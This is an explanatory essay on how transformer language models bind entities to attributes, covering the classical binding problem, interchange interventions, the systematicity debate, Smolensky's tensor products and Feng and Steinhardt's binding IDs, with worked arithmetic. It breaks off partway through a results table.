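# Entity binding in language models and the question of variable binding

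## The binding problem and how it arises in a transformer

Entity binding is the representation of which attribute in a text belongs to which person or thing, not just which ones the text mentions. A language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text, needs it to answer ordinary questions. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, followed by the question, "Which city does Bob live in?" This example comes from *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023). Large models answer such questions easily. LLaMA 30b, the open model used in most of the paper's experiments, scored 99 to 100 percent on them by the paper's calibrated measure.

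To answer correctly, the model must represent which country goes with which person. A network that recorded only the people and countries mentioned would store Alice, Bob, France and Thailand. If the text swapped the countries, so that Alice lived in Thailand's capital and Bob in France's, the record would be the same, but the correct answer for Bob would change from Bangkok to Paris. A network using only that record would give the same answer for both texts, so it would get at least one wrong.

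One way to solve the binding problem is to have a separate detector for every combination, such as one for Bob and Thailand and another for Bob and France. But 1,000 names and 200 countries would require 200,000 detectors just to represent where people live, and a name that wasn't in the training data would have no detector.

### An older problem in vision

The neural network pioneer Frank Rosenblatt described the same difficulty in 1961 with a visual system of four neurons. In von der Malsburg's retelling in *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, one neuron responds to a triangle anywhere in view, another to a square, a third to any object in the upper half of the visual field and the fourth to any object in the lower half. An output cell that should report a square in the upper half can only check whether the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active. When a triangle appears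 above a square, all four neurons are active, so the output cell wrongly reports a square in the upper half. *Variable Binding*, a set of talk notes from Middlesex University, gives the most familiar example, a red square and a blue circle. The groups of neurons for both colours and both shapes all fire, and their activity doesn't indicate which colour the square is.

People also make this mistake under some conditions. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that the visual system registers colours and shapes separately and in parallel, and that focused attention is the "glue" that then joins them into objects. Some of their evidence came from timing six people as they searched for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, where only the combination of colour and shape identified the target. Search times rose linearly with the number of letters on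 the card, as if people checked the letters one by one at about 60 milliseconds each. When the target was any blue letter or any S, so that a single feature was enough to identify it, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds.

The theory also predicts that features will recombine wrongly when attention is elsewhere. *Mind in a Bind*, an Association for Psychological Science report of a lecture by Treisman, describes people who had to focus on black digits on either side of coloured letters and then reported a coloured digit or a black letter. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, argue that the standard explanation of what causes these "illusory conjunctions" needs revision. Whatever their cause, the errors show that a system can register every feature correctly and still pair them wrongly.

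*The Binding Problem* (Treisman, 1996) lists possible solutions for the brain, including cells tuned to particular conjunctions, spatial attention, and synchronised firing, in which neurons that represent the same object fire at the same time. Little of this applies to a language model. Its units have no firing times to synchronise, and the arithmetic above rules out a cell for every conjunction. Its "attention", described below, has little in common with Treisman's beyond the name. Whatever links Bob to Thailand must be somewhere in the numbers the network computes as it processes the text.

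### Entities, roles and variables

In the running example, Alice and Bob are the *entities*, and France and Thailand are the *attributes*. The items that one clause links, such as Bob and Thailand, form an *entity group*.

A *role* is a place in a structure, and a *filler* is whatever occupies it. "John loves Mary" has a lover role and a loved role, filled by John and Mary. "Mary loves John" has the same roles and fillers, but with the fillers swapped. The Alice and Bob text is easier in one respect. People live in countries and not the reverse, so the word "Thailand" is enough to show which role it fills, and the model only has to work out which group it belongs to. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses tasks that are easier in the same way, because the fillers for each role come from separate sets (people from one, food and drink from another). Success on such texts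 is therefore evidence about grouping, but rather weak evidence about roles.

A *variable* is a representation that can take different values and that a process can use without the value being specified in advance. For example, the same line of computer code can look up the capital of *x* whether *x* holds France or Thailand. According to von der Malsburg, the word "binding" comes from logic and rule-based programs, where binding a variable means giving it a value. Conventional computers do this easily by storing the value at an address in memory. Neural networks have no such built-in operation, which is why binding was considered a problem for them.

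Answering the question about Bob also requires the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand. The model learned that fact in training, and it is stored in the *weights*, the numbers that training sets and that stay the same for every text. Bob's country can't be stored there, because the next text may put Bob in Norway. As Feng and Steinhardt point out, a link that holds only in the current context has to be in the *activations*, the numbers that the network computes afresh for each text.

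### What a transformer has to work with

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one. In a large model, this vector is a list of several thousand numbers. It starts out representing only the token itself, then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running total is called the *residual stream*. By the upper layers, the vector at "Thailand" represents much more than which word it is.

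Information moves from one token to another only through *attention*. From the vector at each token, the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query $q_i$ at token $i$ with the key $k_j$ at every token $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and collects the values $v_j$ in those proportions:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\,v_j$$

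Here $d$ is the length of a key. After one more matrix multiplication, the layer adds the result to the residual stream at token $i$. A token's key determines which queries match it, and its value determines what information the layer copies from it. The key and value can encode unrelated properties, so the layer can select a token by one property and copy another.

The sums stop at $i$, so a token receives nothing from later tokens. The vector at "Thailand" can therefore contain information about Bob, whose name comes earlier in the sentence, but the vector at that earlier "Bob" can't contain information about Thailand. Neither vector can contain information from the question, so the model has to bind Bob to Thailand before anything in the text indicates that someone will ask about Bob.

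Attention as written above ignores word order, apart from the cut-off at $i$. The models in Feng and Steinhardt's study use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. The match between a query and a key therefore depends on how far apart their tokens are. Because the rotation is applied only when queries and keys are compared, an experimenter can change a token's apparent position without changing its vector.

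The "Bob" in the final question can easily match the earlier "Bob", but the vector there doesn't contain Thailand, so the model needs another way to reach the country. The vector at "Thailand" may include a copy of Bob's name, which lets a query built from that name find it directly. The vectors at "Bob" and "Thailand" may instead share a mark unrelated to either word. Or the model may work out that Bob is the second person in the text and fetch the second country. All three mechanisms produce the answer "Bangkok", so we can't tell from correct answers alone which one the model uses.

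### Swapping vectors between runs

The standard tool for the job is the *interchange intervention*, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) credits to Geiger and colleagues' work of 2020. The experimenter runs the model on two texts and puts an internal vector from one run in place of the corresponding vector in the other. On the Alice and Bob example, Feng and Steinhardt's version goes like this:

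1. Run the model on the original text and save the vectors at every token.
2. Run it on a second text of the same form, in which (say) Carol lives in the capital of Italy and Dave in the capital of Egypt.
3. Overwrite the saved vectors at "Thailand" with those at "Egypt" from the second run. Leave everything else in the original text as it was.
4. Ask which city Bob lives in.

Feng and Steinhardt replace the chosen token's vectors at all layers and freeze the later tokens, which would otherwise change in response. The experiment therefore tests what each token stores but does not show how the token came to store it.

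If the answer is still "Bangkok" after the swap, either the model does not use the vectors at that token for this question, or it has another copy of the information elsewhere.

An answer of "Cairo" shows that the vectors at this one token supply the country. It is also evidence against the idea that the model ties the country to Bob by copying his name into the country's vector. The Egypt vectors come from a text that never mentioned Bob, where the country belonged to Dave, so the swap would have removed a copied name. The shared mark and the position remain possible explanations. Feng and Steinhardt found this pattern in LLaMA 30b. After they swapped the attribute and asked about the old entity, the model gave high probability to the new attribute.

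If the model showed no clear preference or went back to answering "Paris", that would instead mean the transplanted vectors carried something that matched Dave but not Bob.

A different swap can separate the two remaining explanations. It replaces the vectors at "Thailand", the second country in the first text, with those at "Italy", the first country in the second text. If the model goes by the country's position in the text, its answer for Bob's city becomes Rome. If the vectors carry a mark for "first pair", the model should find no country that matches Bob and two that match Alice. Similar reasoning, with more refined interventions, led Feng and Steinhardt to propose binding IDs, which are tags the model adds to both an entity and its attribute.

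Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead replace the vector at the last token of the prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer, so their results are about how the model looks up a bound item. They also choose pairs of texts for which each rival explanation predicts a different word.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) provides the general theory. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small causal model with named variables, states which part of the network corresponds to each variable, and performs matching swaps in both. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps on which the network's output agrees with the small model's prediction.

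### How much a swap proves

The main alternative is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read some property off a model's internal vectors. A probe might learn to tell from the vector at "Thailand" that the country belongs to Bob. That would show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, since attention copies information widely and much of it may have no effect on the answer. An interchange intervention tests for use by changing the vector and checking whether the answer changes too. This is why *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the correlations that probes find with the "definitive causal claims" that interchange interventions allow.

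Evidence from interventions is not definitive, because an intervention can put the network into a state that no real text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. If the natural vectors fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the disc. The paper also reports such divergence in practice, including in a replication of one of Feng and Steinhardt's interventions, which adds an average difference vector to the activations.

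Grant and colleagues say that this divergence does not by itself make a method invalid. It is harmless when a later layer's weight matrix $W$ sends the stray part $v$ to zero, because then $W(h+v) = Wh$ and nothing downstream changes. It does harm when the unnatural vector activates a pathway that ordinary text never activates. The model may then give the predicted answer through that pathway, and the experimenter will count this as a success.

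Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often interventions succeed through an unnatural route. They planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they would know which interventions relied on them. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts. Methods that search for the direction to swap gave the worst results. On a pronoun-gender task, when the search was trained with the more visible kinds of pathway present, 81 to 100 percent of its successes ran mainly through the planted route. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions showed signs of an unnatural route. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent of successes on a subject-verb agreement task looked suspicious, but Liu and Chen had deliberately barred that search from the genuine signal.

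None of these tasks involved entities and attributes, so the size of the risk for binding experiments is unknown. It is probably smaller when an experiment swaps in a whole vector from another run, because the model did produce that vector and only its combination with the rest of the new run is unnatural. Results should be treated with more suspicion when the search has more freedom. As Liu and Chen recount, Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently expressive mapping can align any network with any algorithm, so a successful match under such a mapping provides no information about the network.

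*PLOT* (2026), a paper on locating variables in networks, notes that a high score supports a hypothesis on the pairs of texts tested but does not prove that the network and the causal model correspond exactly. Tests with two people and two countries cover very little of what a text can contain.

With these cautions, researchers using interchange interventions have found tags, order indices and pointers that language models use to tie entities to their attributes. Classicists, who hold that thinking requires symbols with parts and syntax, argued that neural networks lack the structure of roles and fillers that such symbols have. Do these mechanisms provide that structure, including real variables, or do they do something more limited that gives the same answers on short, simple texts?

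## What classical theorists said neural networks lack

According to the language of thought hypothesis, people think in a mental language called Mentalese. Like English, Mentalese has words that combine into sentences, and the meaning of a sentence depends on what its words mean and how they fit together. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the idea with a deduction. A thinker combines a mental sentence meaning that whales are mammals with another meaning that Moby Dick is a whale, and produces a third meaning that Moby Dick is a mammal. William of Ockham gave the first systematic account of such a language in about 1323. The idea later received little attention for several centuries, until the philosopher Jerry Fodor revived it in *The Language of Thought* (1975), arguing that the best psychological theories of the day already presupposed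 it.

The hypothesis concerns the states in a thinker's head as well as what those states are about. The sentence "it is raining and the shops are shut" describes a situation with two components. Fodor claims that the mental state representing it also has two components, and that one of them is the same representation the thinker would use to think only that it is raining. Philosophers call such components, which have a meaning of their own, *constituents*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, not every part is a constituent. In the sentence about the rain, "the shops are shut" is one, but "raining and the" isn't, because it doesn't mean anything.

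In the 1980s many psychologists became connectionists, modelling the mind with neural networks, in which activity spreads between simple units along weighted connections. These networks had no obvious place for sentences, and some connectionists thought psychology could do without them. Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn responded in 1988.

### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two toy machines that infer A from "A and B". The classical machine has a tape of expressions and a rule that writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears. The rule depends only on form, so it also works on C&D, or when P is itself a complex expression. The connectionist machine has a node for "A and B" linked to a node for A, so that activating the first activates the second. The node labeled "A&B" doesn't contain an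 A, and the machine would run the same way under any other label. To infer C from "C and D", it needs two more nodes and another link.

Classical theorists define a classical system as one that has complex representations made of constituents, and whose processes respond to how those constituents are put together. A machine that stored sentences would not qualify if its behaviour didn't depend on their structure.

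The first premise of the argument is that people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this kind of link between abilities *systematicity*, and they contrast it with learning from a phrase book. A tourist can memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, whereas a native speaker who can say one can always say the other.

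The general claim is that a mind that can represent aRb (*a* stands in relation *R* to *b*) can also represent bRa. Fodor and Pylyshyn think this is true of animals without language as well. Otherwise, some animals could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle, but never the one with the triangle larger than the square. They cite no experiments and say only that they are "prepared to bet" there are no such animals. Several critics listed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, including Daniel Dennett, think Fodor and Pylyshyn exaggerate how systematic thought is. But the premise is hard to deny for simple cases like John and the girl, and even those cases need explaining.

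The second premise explains this. Suppose the thought that aRb consists of representations of *a*, *R* and *b*, with *a* in one position and *b* in another. A thinker who can have this thought already has all the parts of bRa and a way of combining them, so they can also think bRa, provided that each part means the same thing in both arrangements. (Idioms don't meet this condition, so knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't help much with "the man kicked the bucket".) If the thought that aRb had no parts, we would have no more reason to expect everyone who can think it to be able to think bRa than to expect everyone who understands "rabbit" to understand "tree".

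According to the third premise, networks of associated nodes have neither constituents nor processes sensitive to them. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider an obvious way around this, building the roles into the nodes. "John loves Mary" would activate the nodes John-agent, loves and Mary-patient, while "Mary loves John" would activate Mary-agent, loves and John-patient. This distinguishes the two thoughts, but John-agent and John-patient have nothing in common except the spelling of their labels. A network could have one and lack the other, so it would be an accident if everyone who could think the first thought could also think the second.

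The scheme also fails when it has to represent two facts at once. If John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, the active nodes are John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient. The same six nodes are active if John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally. This is the Alice and Bob problem again, with verbs as well as people. More specific nodes would help, such as one for John as a lover of Mary, but the number of nodes would then approach the number of sentences in the language. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite George Miller's estimate that English has about as many twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

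The conclusion is a dilemma for connectionists. If a network lacks constituents and processes that respond to them, it doesn't explain systematicity and so fails as a theory of thought. If it has them, it is a classical system made out of network parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept networks as an account of how the brain implements a language of thought, as a chip implements a program, but deny that such a network would be an alternative to a language of thought.

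The first half of the dilemma allows that some networks can be systematic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone could build a network that represents both aRb and bRa, but could just as well build one that represents only aRb. Nothing about networks as such favours the systematic ones, so the fact that a mind is a network can't explain why all the minds we know of are systematic. Whether training can supply that explanation is a separate question, which large language models have made more pressing.

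### Marcus and values never seen in training

Systematicity is about putting familiar parts into new arrangements. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the psychologist Gary Marcus made a separate demand that also covers unfamiliar parts. He argued that people represent relationships between variables and have operations that apply to every value a variable can take. For example, an English speaker who hears a new verb can immediately add "-ing" to it, because the rule applies to any verb stem.

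One of his test cases was the simple operation of copying the input, $f(x) = x$. Suppose a network receives a binary number, one digit per input unit, and learns to reproduce it on its output units. All the training examples are even numbers, so they end in 0. Given 1111, a person who had picked up the pattern would answer 1111, but standard networks of the period tended to answer 1110.

The reason is easiest to see in a network with no intermediate layer. After each example, a common learning rule changes the weight $w_{ij}$ from input unit $j$ to output unit $i$ by

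$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,(t_i - y_i)\,x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the input digit, $y_i$ is the network's output, $t_i$ is the correct output and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The last input digit is 0 in every training example, so the weights leading out of that unit never change. The last output digit should also be 0 every time, so the weights leading into that unit settle on values that keep it off. What the network learns about the other digits makes no difference, because each output unit has its own weights. The network has learned a separate fact about each digit, and none of these facts is about $x$.

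This failure depends on how the network encodes its input. If a single unit represents the whole number with its activity level, one connection with a weight of 1 copies every number correctly, odd or even. Marcus accepted this but argued that in such a network the unit is the variable and the connection is an operation on it, so the network implements the kind of system it was supposed to replace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore counts him among those who accept Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion and think networks are most useful for explaining how symbol systems are implemented.

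A neural network could therefore meet his demand, but it would need something that represents the variable apart from its current value, some way of attaching a value to it, and operations that use whichever value is attached. Experiments can test this directly by giving a network a value that was absent from its training data.

### Smolensky's tensor products

Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, thought a network could have structured representations without becoming an ordinary symbol machine. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), he showed how to build such representations out of vectors. He began the work as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

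The method treats any structure as a set of roles with fillers. Each role and each filler has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, the network takes their *outer product*, written ⊗, which is a table of each number in the filler vector multiplied by each number in the role vector. It then adds the tables for all the bindings to represent the whole structure.

For example, take "John loves Mary", with vectors of just two numbers:

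$$\text{lover} = (0.6,\ 0.8) \qquad \text{loved} = (0.8,\ -0.6) \qquad \text{John} = (1,\ 2) \qquad \text{Mary} = (3,\ 1)$$

The two bindings and their sum are

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 1.2 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{John}\,\otimes\,\text{lover}} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2.4 & -1.8 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Mary}\,\otimes\,\text{loved}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

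To find out who the lover is, multiply the sum by the lover vector:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.8 - 0.8 \\ 1.2 + 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The result is John. Multiplying by the "loved" vector instead gives (3, 1), which is Mary. This works because the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so multiplying John's table by the "lover" vector gives John times 1, and multiplying Mary's table by it gives Mary times 0.

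"Mary loves John" uses the same four vectors but gives a different table, with rows (2.6, 1.8) and (2.2, −0.4). Multiplying this table by the lover vector gives Mary's vector. If the network only added the two filler vectors, both sentences would give (4, 3), and you couldn't tell who loves whom.

Role vectors don't have to be at right angles. If "loved" were (1, 0), a query with the lover vector would return John plus 0.6 times Mary, or (2.8, 2.6). Smolensky calls this interference *intrusion* and proves that the network can remove it completely if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The query must then use a different vector, one whose dot product is 1 with "lover" and 0 with "loved". Here that vector is (0, 1.25), and the query returns exactly John's vector, (1, 2).

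Linear independence requires at least as many units for representing roles as there are roles, but a network can hold more roles if it tolerates some noise. Smolensky calculates that when role vectors point in random directions, the expected intrusion of one role into another shrinks with the square root of the number of role units. By his formula, a network with about 1,000 role units could hold about 40 bindings before the total intrusion became as large as the correct answer. He considers this estimate very conservative, since intrusions partly cancel out.

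A structure can also fill a role in a larger structure. The table for "John loves Mary" can fill the role of "what Bill believes", which gives a three-dimensional array of numbers. Each further level of nesting multiplies the size of the array.

The multiplication does not by itself solve the problem of two facts. Suppose the only roles are "person" and "country". The representation of a text in which Alice lives in France and Bob in Thailand is then

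$$\text{Alice}\otimes\text{person} + \text{France}\otimes\text{country} + \text{Bob}\otimes\text{person} + \text{Thailand}\otimes\text{country}$$

and the sum is the same if Alice and Bob swap countries. Smolensky describes this with pairs of letters: when the roles are "first position" and "second position", *ab* and *cd* together look the same as *ad* and *cb*. One of his remedies is to define a role by its neighbour, so that the network binds *a* to the role "followed by *b*" and *c* to the role "followed by *d*". The roles have to say which pair an item belongs to, and the outer product can only preserve distinctions that the roles already make.

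### Whether constituents have to be present

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the table for "John loves Mary" doesn't contain John. By their definition, one expression is a classical constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". To *token* an expression is to produce an instance of it, for example by writing it on a page. Nobody can write "John loves Mary" without writing "John". But in the example above, the network's state is the four numbers 3, −1, 2 and 1, and John's vector (1, 2) is neither a row nor a column of the table.

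Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, thinks Fodor and McLaughlin's real concern is causation. If the vector for John isn't present in the tensor product, it can't cause anything, so no process can be sensitive to it. They say the tensor product at most represents a structure without having one, as a single code word might stand for a whole sentence. They accept that tensor products have constituents "in an extended sense", but they don't think these can explain systematicity.

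The arithmetic of the example is a problem for this objection. If the role vectors had been (1, 0) and (0, 1), the table would have had John in its left column and Mary in its right, both plainly present. Replacing those vectors with (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) reflects them in a line through the origin. This turns the table into the one with 3, −1, 2 and 1, and reflecting the query vectors in the same way gives the same answers as before. Smolensky makes the general point that, with a few qualifications, a network whose units only compute weighted sums behaves the same whether its roles are localised or spread out in this way. The equivalence fails once a network has nonlinear units, as all interesting networks do, but at least in the linear case, whether we can see John in the table seems not to affect what the table can cause.

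Tim van Gelder answered by distinguishing two kinds of compositionality. A written sentence is *concatenative* because its words are physically there in a row. A representation has *functional* compositionality if general and reliable processes can build it from its constituents and recover them from it. For example, if we encode the pair $(m, n)$ as $2^m \times 3^n$, then (3, 1) becomes 24 and (1, 3) becomes 54. The numeral 24 contains no 1, but we can recover both numbers and their order by factorising it. On van Gelder's view, connectionists can have compositional representations and still reject the language of thought, because he took classicists to be committed to concatenation.

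This shows that a network can store structure without concatenation. It doesn't show whether a process can use that structure without first extracting its parts. If the network had to extract John and Mary every time it used the sentence, the classicist could attribute everything it did with the sentence to the extracted tokens.

David Chalmers addressed this in a 1990 experiment with a type of network that Jordan Pollack had invented. As Aydede explains it, Pollack's network has three groups of input units, a single smaller group in the middle and three groups of output units, and it is trained to reproduce its input at the output. To encode "A and B", the experimenter puts the vectors for A, "and" and B into the three input groups, and the pattern in the middle becomes a compressed code for the whole expression. The output half of the network can decode this pattern. The pattern can also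 be used as one of the three inputs, so the network can encode nested expressions. Chalmers encoded simple active and passive sentences this way. He then trained a second network to turn the code for an active sentence directly into the code for its passive, without decoding it first, and this network also succeeded on sentences outside its training set.

Turning "John loves Mary" into "Mary is loved by John" depends on which name is in which role, so the second network must have been using that information in its compressed form. This directly answers the causal objection. But the sentences were short and simple, and training produced the result, so it does little to show why every mind should be systematic. Aydede sees serious technical difficulties here and thinks it remains unproven whether structure-sensitive processing is possible without explicit constituents. He notes that Fodor and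 McLaughlin never really argue that it is impossible, and mostly ask how else it could work.

Aydede also thinks both sides have misunderstood what is at stake. Propositional logic, for instance, needs some basic sentences and some operations that combine them, such as "and" and "not". The operations must give different results for different inputs, and it must be possible to work out which operation produced any complex sentence, and from what inputs. Writing symbols in a row meets these requirements, but so does any other notation whose parts can be recovered, including one made of vectors. Aydede concludes that a network with combinatorial representations and processes sensitive to their structure has a language of thought, however it stores the constituents. Connectionists like Smolensky would then have found a new kind of language of thought, though they were looking for an alternative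 to one.

This seems the right way to treat concatenation, and it makes the question easier to investigate. Researchers need to find out whether the network can recover the filler of a role and whether its later processing uses that information, but they don't need to find a copy of "John" inside it. Fodor and McLaughlin's objection still has some force, because a probe may extract a constituent that the network never uses. The evidence therefore has to come from interventions.

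### Six conditions for variable binding

The six conditions below combine what Fodor and Pylyshyn, Marcus, and Smolensky each required of variable binding or built into their own accounts of it. None of them wrote such a list. The conditions cover only whether a system has variable binding, and omit Fodor and Pylyshyn's further demand for an explanation of why every mind has it.

1. The role marker carries no information about the filler. This comes from Smolensky, whose vector for "lover" is the same whether John or Mary fills the role. A node for John-agent fails, because it identifies the role and the person together.

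2. Any filler will do, including new ones. This is Marcus's demand. The network that had seen only even numbers fails it. The tensor product meets it as far as representation goes, since the network can multiply a role vector by any filler vector of the right length.

3. One filler can occupy different roles, and the difference is recoverable. The source is Fodor and Pylyshyn's case of aRb and bRa. John must be the same John as lover and as loved, and the system must be able to tell which he is.

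4. A binding can be changed. This belongs to the notion of a variable that Marcus took from algebra and computer programming, where *x* may be 3 now and 5 later. With tensor products, replacing John with Bill as the lover means subtracting John ⊗ lover and adding Bill ⊗ lover. Mary's binding stays as it was.

5. Processes act on the role, whatever fills it. Fodor and Pylyshyn's rule for getting P from P&Q is the model, and Marcus's operations over variables require the same thing. A network that had to learn separately how to answer "Who is the lover?" for each possible lover would fail.

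6. A bound structure can itself fill a role. Fodor and Pylyshyn require this when they let P in P&Q be a complex expression, and Smolensky provides for it by using one tensor product as the filler in another. A system that meets this condition can represent that John loves Mary, and also that Bill believes that John loves Mary, with the whole of the first representation in the role of what Bill believes.

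## Binding IDs as shared tags on entity and attribute

Smolensky showed how a network could bind items to roles by multiplying vectors. Feng and Steinhardt looked at what trained language models do, and found a simpler method that relies on addition. They call it the *binding ID mechanism*. On their account, a model that reads about Alice in France and Bob in Thailand does the following:

1. It assigns each entity group a tag, the binding ID. The tag doesn't depend on the words in the group. The first group gets tag 0 and the second gets tag 1, whoever the people are and wherever they live.
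2. At "Alice" it stores a vector that represents both Alice and tag 0, and at "France" a vector that represents both France and tag 0. It does the same at "Bob" and "Thailand" with tag 1.
3. When a question asks about Bob, it retrieves the country whose tag matches Bob's.

So neither the vector at "Bob" nor the one at "Thailand" identifies the other. According to this account, the word and the tag are also the only information in these vectors that affects the answer. Except where noted, the experiments below used LLaMA 30b, a model from 2023, and texts with two entity groups.

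### Replacing vectors and moving them

If a country's vector contains only the country and a tag, replacing it with the vector of another country that has the same tag should make the model treat the new country as Bob's. Feng and Steinhardt call this property *factorizability*. The swap of Thailand for Egypt described earlier is one test of it. They also replaced Bob's vectors with Dave's, which should make the model place Dave in Thailand. Replacing both the name and the country should make it place Dave in Egypt and have no country for Bob. The results agreed with these predictions. After both replacements, the model gave all the countries roughly equal probabilities when asked about Bob.

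For names, the swap also had to include the vector at the next token, because the model stores binding information in both places. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found something similar for the name in the question. Blocking attention from the end of the prompt to that name reduced accuracy from 98 to 37 percent, and also blocking attention to the token after it reduced accuracy to 6 percent.

The other prediction is *position independence*. A model that matches tags should give the same answers wherever the tagged vectors appear to be in the text. Rotary position encoding makes this easy to test, because an experimenter can make the vector at position 5 appear to be at position 12 by rotating its key by the angle for 12 instead of the angle for 5. Feng and Steinhardt moved the two names past each other one step at a time until they had swapped places, then did the same with the two countries.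 If the model had paired people and countries by position, its answers would have reversed.

For the names, the probabilities hardly changed. For the countries, they changed slightly, and whichever country seemed to come later in the text always became more likely, no matter whom the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias, not a form of binding. Rotary encoding tends to weaken attention to distant tokens, which would favour the country nearer the question. The bias is also easy to correct without knowing the right answers. Their calibrated accuracy subtracts each country's median log probability across questions about both people, and the correct country then scores highest. This reply is convincing because a preference that is the same for both questions can't indicate which country is Bob's.

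Feng and Steinhardt argue informally that the two properties together imply the mechanism. Factorizability means that all that matters about a country's vector is which country it represents and which group it came from. Position independence means that the arrangement of the vectors doesn't matter, so only the group number can connect Bob with Thailand.

The group number may still be related to order. Moving a finished vector changes its apparent position during lookup, but the model may already have encoded "second country" in the vector when it first read the text. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports that the tags depend on a small set of directions that encode order.

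### The tags as vectors

The account so far doesn't say how a vector represents a word and a tag together. Feng and Steinhardt's hypothesis is that the model simply adds them:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k) \qquad\qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $\Gamma_E(e,k)$ is the vector at entity $e$ in group $k$, $f_E(e)$ represents the entity itself, and $b_E(k)$ is the tag. The second formula has the same form for an attribute $a$. A binding ID is a pair of vectors, $b_E(k)$ for the entity and $b_A(k)$ for the attribute. The two vectors need not be similar, but they count as one tag because the model matches them with each other.

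An experimenter can only observe the sums. If you added the same vector to every tag and subtracted it from every word, the sums would stay the same, so no experiment on them could reveal the tags themselves. But it can reveal the difference between two tags:

$$\Delta_A(k) = b_A(k) - b_A(0) \approx \text{average of } Z_{A_k} - \text{average of } Z_{A_0}$$

where $Z_{A_k}$ is the vector at the attribute of group $k$. Feng and Steinhardt estimated these averages from 500 samples. Because the countries in both places come from the same list, the part of the average that represents countries is about the same in both places and cancels out.

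They used this difference, $\Delta_A(1)$, to swap the tags of France and Thailand directly, adding it to the vector at France and subtracting it from the vector at Thailand.

To see how this works with small numbers, suppose that

$$f_A(\text{France}) = (4, 1, 0) \qquad f_A(\text{Thailand}) = (1, 3, 0) \qquad b_A(0) = (0, 1, 2) \qquad b_A(1) = (1, 0, -2)$$

In the original text, France has tag 0 and Thailand has tag 1, so the vectors are

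$$\text{France: } (4, 2, 2) \qquad\qquad \text{Thailand: } (2, 3, -2)$$

In a text with the countries in reverse order, Thailand would have the vector (1, 4, 2) and France (5, 1, −2). Averaging over the two texts gives (2.5, 3, 2) for the first country and (3.5, 2, −2) for the second. Subtracting the first average from the second gives (1, −1, −4), which equals $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$.

Now suppose a question about Bob leads the model to form the query (0, 0, −1), which picks out tag 1. For simplicity, let each country's key be its whole vector and ignore the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$. The query scores −2 with France and 2 with Thailand, so about 98 percent of the attention goes to Thailand and the model answers "Bangkok". After the tag swap, the vectors are

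$$\text{France: } (4, 2, 2) + (1, -1, -4) = (5, 1, -2) \qquad \text{Thailand: } (2, 3, -2) - (1, -1, -4) = (1, 4, 2)$$

The same query now scores 2 with France and −2 with Thailand, so the model answers "Paris". If we also swap the tags of Alice and Bob, a question about Bob produces a query for tag 0, (0, 0, 1). This query scores −2 with France and 2 with Thailand, so the model answers "Bangkok" again.

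LLaMA 30b behaved the same way. The table shows accuracy measured against the original text, so a value near zero means the model reliably gave the other person's city. If the swap had only made the model choose between the two cities at random, accuracy would have been around 0.5.

| Tags exchanged | First person | Second person | First person, random vector | Second person, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
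| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
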